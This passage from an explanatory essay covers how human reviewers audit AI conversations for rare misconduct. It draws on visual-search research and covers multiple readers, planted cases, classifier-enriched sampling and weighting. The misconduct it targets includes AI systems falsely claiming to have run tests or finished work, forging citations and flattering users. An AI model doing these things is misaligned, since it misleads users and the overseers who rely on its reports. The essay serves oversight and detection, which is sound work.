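Rarity causes similar behaviour, since people who rarely find a target also give up sooner and flag less. An auditor who sees a reviewer clearing conversations faster each hour can't tell from that alone whether the cause is tiredness, rarity or growing skill. In the English trial, performance improved as readers sped up.

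### Two people and the same image

A second reader should help because two people are unlikely to miss exactly the same things, but the laboratory evidence is mixed. Peltier and Becker report that in the 2007 baggage experiments from Wolfe's laboratory, neither searching in pairs nor being forced to slow down improved detection of rare targets. Kunar and colleagues agree about slowing down but cite the same experiments as evidence that a second searcher helps. Both accounts of the pairs could be partly right, since a pair can catch more targets than one person would and still miss more when targets are rare than when they are common.

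*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes two experiments with clearer gains. In one, pairs reading mammograms missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers. In the other, each person searched for a different type of target, which also reduced misses when targets were rare. An auditor could similarly ask one person to look only for forged citations and another only for false claims about completed work.

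The benefit of a second or third reader depends heavily on how the answers are combined. Many labelling projects take a majority vote, and Epping and colleagues show how this can fail. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as blasts or normal. The students knew what share of the images were blasts and received no feedback during the main task. When 10% were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes of seven randomly drawn answers per image missed slightly more.

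To see why, let p be the chance that one reader catches a target, and suppose that three readers decide independently. All three catch it with probability p³. Exactly two catch it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who misses. A majority therefore catches it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 48.9%, the students' hit rate, a panel of three would catch 48.4% of targets and a panel of seven about 47.6%. The larger panel does worse because a majority vote favors whatever most reviewers do, and most of them miss the target. A majority vote helps when reviewers catch more than half of the targets. At a hit rate of 70%, a panel of three would catch 78%.

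If one flag is enough, the chance that at least one of three readers catches the target is 1 − (1 − p)³, or 87% at p = 48.9%. This rule also keeps every reader's false alarms. The table applies different rules to the strict reviewer from the earlier example (d′ = 2, criterion = 1) in 1,000 conversations, 10 of them deceptive.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Targets missed, of 10 | Harmless items flagged, of 990 |
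|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 23 |
| Two readers, one flag is enough | 75% | 4.5% | 2.5 | 45 |
| Three readers, one flag is enough | 87.5% | 6.7% | 1.3 | 66 |
| Three readers, majority vote | 50% | 0.15% | 5 | 1.5 |

The majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms and none of the misses. It would suit an audit whose main problem is doubtful flags, such as a count of flattering replies, but would be a poor way to search for break-ins.

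An auditor could get the same 75% hit rate from one reader by asking for a more liberal criterion, but that reader would flag about 91 harmless conversations, compared with 45 for two readers. At four minutes a conversation, checking the 46 extra flags takes about three hours, while a second reader takes another 67. On these figures, persuading one reader to flag more takes much less time, provided that the reader can do it.

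The table also assumes that readers miss cases independently. If two readers each catch 70% of cases and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 9%. But suppose 20% of cases are so well hidden that nobody notices them, and each reader independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but both will miss the same cases about 21% of the time. Low prevalence can push all readers toward the same mistakes, as Epping and colleagues point out. Readers who all skip the middle of long logs will also miss the same cases there.

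Two readers also provide a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. The two people who read 80 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent flagged 15 and 9, with 8 in common. The first reader therefore caught 8 of the second reader's 9, which suggests a hit rate of about 89% if they worked independently. The total number of defects would then be about 15 ÷ 0.89, or 17. Together they flagged 16, so both would have missed about one. The estimate is too low if the readers tend to miss the same defects, and it is nearly useless when the sample contains only one or two real cases.

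### Rewards, pledges and false scores

The formula for the best criterion implies that a reward can counteract rarity if the reviewer loses enough from a miss. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the reviewer would have to lose 999 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm for c = 0 to be the best setting. Hardly any employer could run such a scheme, and nobody would know about most of the misses anyway. Planting 50 known cases among 1,000 conversations lowers the required ratio to about 20 and lets the auditor see which of them the reviewer missed.

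Experiments on rewards have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that one team restored detection of rare targets by paying more for them, while two others reported contradictory findings. In the paper's own experiments, each with 36 online participants, people searched for three kinds of target and earned points that counted towards a £25 lottery. They found the rarer targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned more points than when every target earned the same. But rarity still affected performance more than the points did.

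Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate people without paying for hits. In their first experiment, 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Both figures were invented. These participants then missed far fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their d′ did not reliably change, so the false score made their criterion more liberal. Telling people they were doing better than average had no detectable effect.

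In a second experiment, the researchers gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. Misses did not fall, and false alarms rose. The earlier experiment, which falsely told people they had missed targets, had reduced misses but also increased false alarms.

When participants signed a pledge to do their best, the low-prevalence effect shrank in a search for letters but not in a search of mammograms. In the last experiment, the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task beforehand, and participants missed fewer cancers.

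An auditor who copied the false scores would mislead employees about their own competence. This does little harm to a student in an experiment, but a reviewer might worry about losing their job, work unpaid hours to catch up, or accept retraining for a fault they don't have. Reviewers who discovered the deception would also have reason to distrust the genuine feedback on planted cases, which is useful only if they believe it.

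It seems that auditors could get this benefit without lying. The false score probably worked by convincing people that they were missing many targets, and reviewers who search for rare misconduct often do miss many. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted cases, the auditor can tell the reviewer that they missed 30%. An auditor who has planted nothing can still describe how an earlier missed case affected a user. No published study has tested either method on people who read transcripts, but both carry little risk.

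### Long transcripts read at the reader's own pace

No published study appears to have measured how reviewers' hit rate changes during a shift of reading AI conversations. The airport results suggest that any decline should be small at a comfortable pace. Screeners often take only about six seconds per bag, according to Donnelly and colleagues, and their hit rate fell most clearly when images arrived fast. A reviewer who spends four minutes on a conversation is under less time pressure.

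However, a count of conversations per minute does not measure how hard the reviewer is working. Reading 1,500 words in four minutes leaves little time to check a claim against an action log. A reviewer who sets the pace can also skim the last exchanges of each conversation without anybody noticing. Auditors could therefore record reading time per word and check whether it falls during a shift. A fall would not always mean carelessness, since the English readers of mammograms improved as they sped up.

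A 20-minute limit would suit short conversations better than long agent logs. A reviewer could read five four-minute conversations in that time, but an agent's log can cover ten hours of activity or more. A reviewer who stops in the middle of such a log has to remember, an hour later, what the agent claimed near the start. Breaks between conversations, or between stages of a long log, would avoid this. The field trial supports letting reviewers stop when they feel tired, and a company that allows this should make sure that stopping doesn't count against them.

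Auditors can check for tiredness in their own data if they shuffle the conversations, so that cases are equally likely early and late in a shift. There will usually be too few real cases to compare, but auditors can compare the hit rates for planted cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% in the first half of a shift to 60% in the second, an auditor needs about 350 planted cases in each half. At 50 planted cases per 1,000 conversations, that means 14,000 conversations and nearly 1,000 hours of reading. A team can collect this much data in a few months, but a single reviewer would need much longer.

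As with planted cases, whether a second reader is worth the time depends on whether the auditor could read more conversations instead. If two readers independently go through the same sample and each catches 70% of cases, the first finds 70 of every 100 and the second adds 21. The same hours spent on a fresh sample of the same size would find another 70, so a fresh sample is the better way to find examples of misconduct. When the set is fixed, as in the search for break-ins, a second reader is worth the time if a flag from either reader is enough for a further check. The second reader should preferably take the conversations in a different order and start from a different part of each long log, so that the two are less likely to miss the same cases. Running the same AI model twice over the logs would probably help less, because both runs are likely to overlook the same things.

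Paying reviewers per conversation would work against these measures, because a reviewer who skims earns more than one who checks the log. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives reviewers no reason to look harder. A bonus for catching planted cases, with a deduction for flagging harmless conversations, would give them a reason. The auditor would need to keep the deduction small, because a reviewer who fears it will again wait for stronger evidence before flagging.

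## Enriching the sample before people read it

Enriching a sample raises the share of targets by using real cases instead of planted ones. Software first sorts the conversations into a small group that probably contains many targets and a large group that probably contains few, and reviewers read a much larger share of the small group. The software may apply a simple rule, such as flagging chats where the AI claims to have run tests but the log contains none. It may also be a classifier, which scores each conversation by how likely it is to contain a target.

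An auditor who only needs examples of misconduct can have reviewers read only the flagged conversations. An auditor who wants to estimate a rate must also have them read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because the software will miss some cases.

### What each case stands for

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain deception. A classifier flags 10,000 conversations, and 800 of them contain deception. The 990,000 unflagged conversations include the other 200. The auditor knows the size of each group but not how many deceptive conversations it contains. Reviewers read 500 random conversations from the flagged group and 2,000 from the unflagged group.

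The reviewers read one in 20 flagged conversations and one in 495 unflagged ones, so each case they find stands for 20 cases in the first group or 495 in the second. A case's weight is one divided by the chance that its conversation was selected. Reviewers who make no mistakes should find about 40 cases in the flagged sample, which stand for 800. The 2,000 unflagged conversations they read contain 0.4 cases on average, so there are usually none to find. The table assumes exactly 40 cases in the flagged sample.

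| Cases found among the 2,000 unflagged | How often this happens | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 800 |
| One | 27% | 1,295 |
| Two | 5% | 1,790 |
| Three or more | 1% | 2,285 or more |

Over many such audits, the estimates would average 1,000, the true number. But the estimate from any one audit depends mainly on whether the unflagged sample contains a case. If it contains one and the reviewer misses it, the estimate falls from 1,295 to 800. Missing a flagged case lowers the estimate by only 20, so one miss among the unflagged conversations matters as much as about 25 among the flagged ones. The miss here brings the estimate closer to the true number, but over many audits such misses pull the average below it.

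Enrichment is still much better than reading at random. A random sample of 2,500 conversations would contain two or three cases, compared with about 40 in the enriched sample. The standard deviation of the estimated total would be about 630 cases with the random sample and about 340 with the enriched one. Reviewers would have to read about 8,800 random conversations to match the enriched sample's precision.

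The auditor also has to decide how to divide the reading between the two groups. The chance error is smallest when the number read from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group's conversations that are cases. In the example, this gives about 400 flagged and 2,100 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would spend about five-sixths of their time on the unflagged group, which contains a fifth of the cases. The auditor does not know p in advance but can estimate it roughly from an earlier audit.

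*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also varies the chance of selection within each group, so that reviewers see the most suspicious items most often. The ideal sample would contain only true cases, but drawing it would require knowing the answers beforehand. Keeping the groups protects the estimate when the classifier's scores are unreliable. Without them, a true case with a score near zero would have almost no chance of selection, and a very large weight in the estimate if selected.

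Very unequal weights make an estimate less precise than one from the same number of equally weighted cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model labels a weighted sample, and the system's dashboards report an "effective sample size" for this reason. One common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, 40 cases with a weight of 20 and one with a weight of 495 carry about as much information as six equally weighted cases.

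### The conversations the software did not flag

If the auditor gives reviewers the two samples as separate piles, those with the flagged pile will find a case in about one conversation in 12. In the other pile, only one conversation in 4,950 (0.02%) contains a case, and most reviewers will never see one. If the low-prevalence effect applies to transcripts, reviewers will miss a larger share of the cases in this second pile, where each miss matters more.

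For example, if reviewers catch 90% of the flagged cases and 50% of the unflagged ones, the estimate will average 820. An auditor who corrected the whole total using the 90% rate measured on flagged conversations would get 911, which is still too low.

A better classifier makes deception rarer among the unflagged conversations. If it flagged 950 of the 1,000 cases instead of 800, only one unflagged conversation in 19,800 would contain deception, and a sample of 2,000 would include a case about one time in ten. Sawyer and Hancock described the same pattern for email filters. Misses would also matter less, since reviewers who missed every unflagged case would undercount the total by only 5%.

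However, the auditor can't easily tell which classifier they have. If perfect reviewers find nothing in 2,000 unflagged conversations, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15%. There could then be as many as 1,485 cases among the 990,000 unflagged conversations, which is more than there are in the whole million. To show that the unflagged group holds no more than 200 cases, reviewers would have to find none in 14,850 conversations, which would take 990 hours at four minutes each.

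### One mixed queue

Auditors can avoid giving reviewers a pile with almost no cases by shuffling the two samples together and hiding which group each conversation came from. In the example, the mixed sample would contain about 40 cases in 2,500 conversations, a prevalence of 1.6%, or 80 times that of the unflagged pile. Hiding the group also removes a reason to read the unflagged conversations less carefully.

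The auditor can raise the prevalence further by including more flagged conversations, but if reading time is fixed, this leaves room for fewer unflagged ones. The table compares four queues of 2,500 conversations, assuming perfect reviewers.

| Queue | Experienced prevalence | What one unflagged case stands for | Typical chance error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 at random, without a classifier | 0.1% | 400 (any case) | 630 |
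| 500 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 1.6% | 495 | 340 |
| 1,250 flagged, 1,250 unflagged | 4.0% | 792 | 400 |
| 2,000 flagged, 500 unflagged | 6.4% | 1,980 | 630 |

The richest queue gives an estimate no more precise than one from random reading. It might still be best for an auditor who only wants examples, since it contains about 160 cases.

Nobody appears to have tested a mixed queue on people who read transcripts. The nearest evidence is a labelling contest that Epping and colleagues ran, in which a mix of images with a higher share of targets reduced misses, although feedback and prizes may have contributed.

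Shuffling may not hide the groups completely. If the classifier mostly flags chats about programming, reviewers may notice that nearly all the deception they find is in those chats and start to skim the others. Auditors could make this less likely by having the classifier flag some chats on each common subject, even where its scores are lower.

### Showing reviewers the machine's flag

Showing reviewers the flag could help them find cases. Researchers have studied whether such flags help using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images.

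Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had 24 people search for cancers in 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained one. On some images, a red box marked a suspicious area. The researchers decided where the boxes went, and participants knew the boxes could be wrong. The last row of the table shows how an earlier group did without boxes.

| Position of the box | Share of cancers | Cancers missed |
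|---|---|---|
| Around the cancer | 60% | 5.6% |
| Elsewhere on the image | 20% | 14.8% |
| No box | 20% | 25.8% |
| All cancers (calculated) | 100% | 11.5% |
| Earlier group, no boxes on any image | 100% | 10.2% |

Participants found more cancers when a box marked them, but they missed so many of the unmarked ones that their overall miss rate was no lower than the earlier group's. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance, meaning that people search less carefully when they expect the software to find the target. When half of the images contained a cancer, participants missed only 1.7% of the unmarked cancers, so over-reliance was a much bigger problem when cancers were rare. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) likewise found that marks made people miss more unmarked targets, and that this effect was larger at low prevalence.

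The boxes looked more useful in a harder task, in which participants searched for several kinds of cancerous and benign lumps. Participants with boxes missed about 10% of the rare cancers, compared with 20% for another group without them. But their false alarm rate was about 36%, compared with 13%. Higher rates of both hits and false alarms suggest that the boxes mainly made people more willing to flag.

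A label on a conversation is more like a message beside an image than a box drawn on it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested such messages on 152 people, with cancers in 10% of the images and a message that was right about two-thirds of the time. People missed more cancers when the software had not reported one, and raised more false alarms when it had reported one that wasn't there. The misses depended more on the software when every image carried a verdict, including "Cancer Absent", than when a message appeared only on suspicious images. One of the four versions showed the opposite pattern for misses, which they could not explain. No group worked without messages, so the experiments do not show whether the messages helped overall.

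Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning about the software made no difference. A strong warning, with explicit instructions about the marks, reduced false alarms at 10% prevalence but did not reduce misses.

The timing of the marks seems to matter more. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing the marks at once with showing them only after people had given a first answer. People missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared at once and 21% when they appeared later, with no reliable difference in false alarms. But with the delay, people more often ignored a correct mark that contradicted their first answer, so they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared at once.

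In another of Kunar's experiments, people could choose whether to see the marks and did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Drew and colleagues had found that showing marks on request did not make people miss more unmarked targets, but Kunar notes that Drew's participants earned points for good results and so had a reason to use the marks.

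Other studies have found benefits from AI assistance. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* measured how well radiologists separated cancers from healthy tissue, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their score rose from 83.0 without AI to between 84.0 and 88.4 with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's findings. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. This average can also rise while radiologists do worse on the cancers that the AI misses.

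An auditor estimating a rate should care most about those missed cases, because each one stands for 495. Showing flags would probably lower the hit rate among the unflagged conversations. It is safer to reveal the flags only after reviewers finish the whole batch, and to keep both their first answers and any changes. Revealing each flag right after a first answer is riskier, because reviewers who expect a second look may take less care with the first. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people inspected less of an image when they expected the software's marks to follow.

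### AI triage in mammography

Screening services can also use software to decide who reads an image, or how many people do. In the simplest arrangement, an AI model replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review, reports that this found more cancers than two radiologists did. A person still reads every image, and a second person can decide if the first disagrees with the AI.

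Triage goes further and gives images different amounts or kinds of human attention depending on the software's verdict. Patterson and Kunar discuss a proposal to send the images the software flags to experienced readers and the rest to less experienced ones. They argue that this would be a mistake in cancer screening, because less experienced readers may rely more on the software, which would make them more likely to miss cancers it had not flagged.

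*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment that supports this concern. Readers judged mammograms with software that sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice. Their accuracy was roughly 80% when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

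Giving the flagged conversations to senior reviewers and the apparently harmless ones to new staff would also cause a problem. In the example, it would put the least experienced people on the conversations where one miss can remove 495 cases from the estimate. A mixed queue avoids this because everyone reads both kinds without knowing which is which.

Mammography also has a check that audits mostly lack. When software and readers both miss a cancer, symptoms or the next screening often reveal it later. A user who believed a chatbot's false claim may never find out, so auditors who stop reading unflagged conversations may never learn what they are missing.

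### What a rich queue does to the figures

Reviewers flag more readily when they see targets more often, and weighting multiplies the extra false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the 2,000 unflagged conversations, they raise two false alarms. Each counts as 495 conversations after weighting, so together they add 990 to the estimate and nearly double it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that when violations are rare, labelling errors push the measured rate upward. As a rule of thumb, it suggests correcting the estimate once the false alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that would be one false alarm in 10,000 harmless items.

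A second reader should therefore recheck every conversation that the first reader flagged but the classifier did not, before the auditor applies the weights. The second reader should not know which group a conversation came from. Otherwise they might dismiss real cases because the classifier had not flagged them.

For vaguely defined kinds of misconduct, an enriched queue could have the opposite effect, as in the document-review studies. A reviewer who has just read several blatant examples of flattery may not flag a mild one.

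Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in a test session where cancers were common, so a hit rate measured on an enriched sample probably does not apply to a random one. Kunar points out that researchers usually test detection software on enriched sets of mammograms, so the results may not predict how readers will perform with it when cancers are rare.

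Switching from a random sample to an enriched one can create a false trend. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of cases in last year's random sample and catch 85% in this year's enriched one, while the true rate of deception stays at 0.1%. The reported rate will rise from 0.07% to 0.085%, an apparent increase of about a fifth. The auditor can avoid this by using both methods on the same month's conversations before switching.

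### Misconduct the classifier cannot see

A classifier flags conversations that resemble the misconduct its developers knew about. A new kind of misconduct can fall in the unflagged group, where reviewers read only one conversation in 495. Suppose a new kind occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations and the classifier flags none of them. The 2,000 unflagged conversations that reviewers read then have about a 6% chance of including at least one example. A random sample of 2,500 would have about a 7% chance, so enrichment makes this misconduct slightly harder to find, and both methods would probably miss it.

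Software can instead look for unusual behaviour without a definition of misconduct. *Hodoscope* compares the actions of one group of AI agents with those of other groups and shows reviewers the actions that are much more common in the first. In three tests, reviewers using this method reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions. A version that chose actions based only on how different they were from one another did worse than random selection in two of the three tests.

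The method needs a suitable comparison. If all the models being compared flatter their users equally often, flattery will not stand out. The method can suggest new kinds of misconduct for the auditor to add to the classifier, but the auditor cannot use its selections to estimate how often misconduct occurs, because each action's chance of selection is unknown.

### Adding planted cases to an enriched queue

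Enrichment and planting solve different problems, so an auditor can use both. The queue with 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations gave the most precise estimate in the table, but its prevalence was only 1.6%. Adding 125 planted cases would raise the prevalence to about 6.3%, almost the same as in the richest queue, without increasing the weight of an unflagged case. Reading them would add a little over eight hours to the roughly 167 needed for the rest.

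The planted cases should include some that the classifier misses, so that the auditor can measure the hit rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases. To get both kinds, the auditor can run the classifier on possible planted cases and keep some that it flags and some that it does not.

Suppose reviewers catch 85% of the real cases in flagged conversations and 60% of those in unflagged ones, and they find 34 cases among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. The flagged group then contains an estimated 34 × 20 ÷ 0.85 = 800 cases, and the unflagged group 1 × 495 ÷ 0.6 = 825. The correction removes the effect of misses on average, but it gives the single unflagged case even more influence on the total. Only reading more unflagged conversations would reduce that influence.

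Planted cases can also test the classifier. If the auditor adds 100 known cases to the million conversations before the classifier runs, and the classifier flags 80 of them, its estimated hit rate is 80%. Dividing the 800 cases in the flagged group by 80% gives an estimated total of 1,000, without anyone reading an unflagged conversation. The 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which gives a total between about 920 and 1,130. Uncertainty about the 800 would widen this range somewhat, but it would stay much narrower than the range from reading 2,000 unflagged conversations.

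This estimate assumes that the planted cases are as easy to detect as real ones. If real deception is subtler, the classifier will catch less than 80% of it and the estimated total will be too low, but the calculation will not reveal the error. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations does not depend on this assumption, so an auditor should do some of it even when the planted cases give a more precise figure. If reviewers find several real cases in a small unflagged sample, the classifier is probably missing more than the planted cases suggested.
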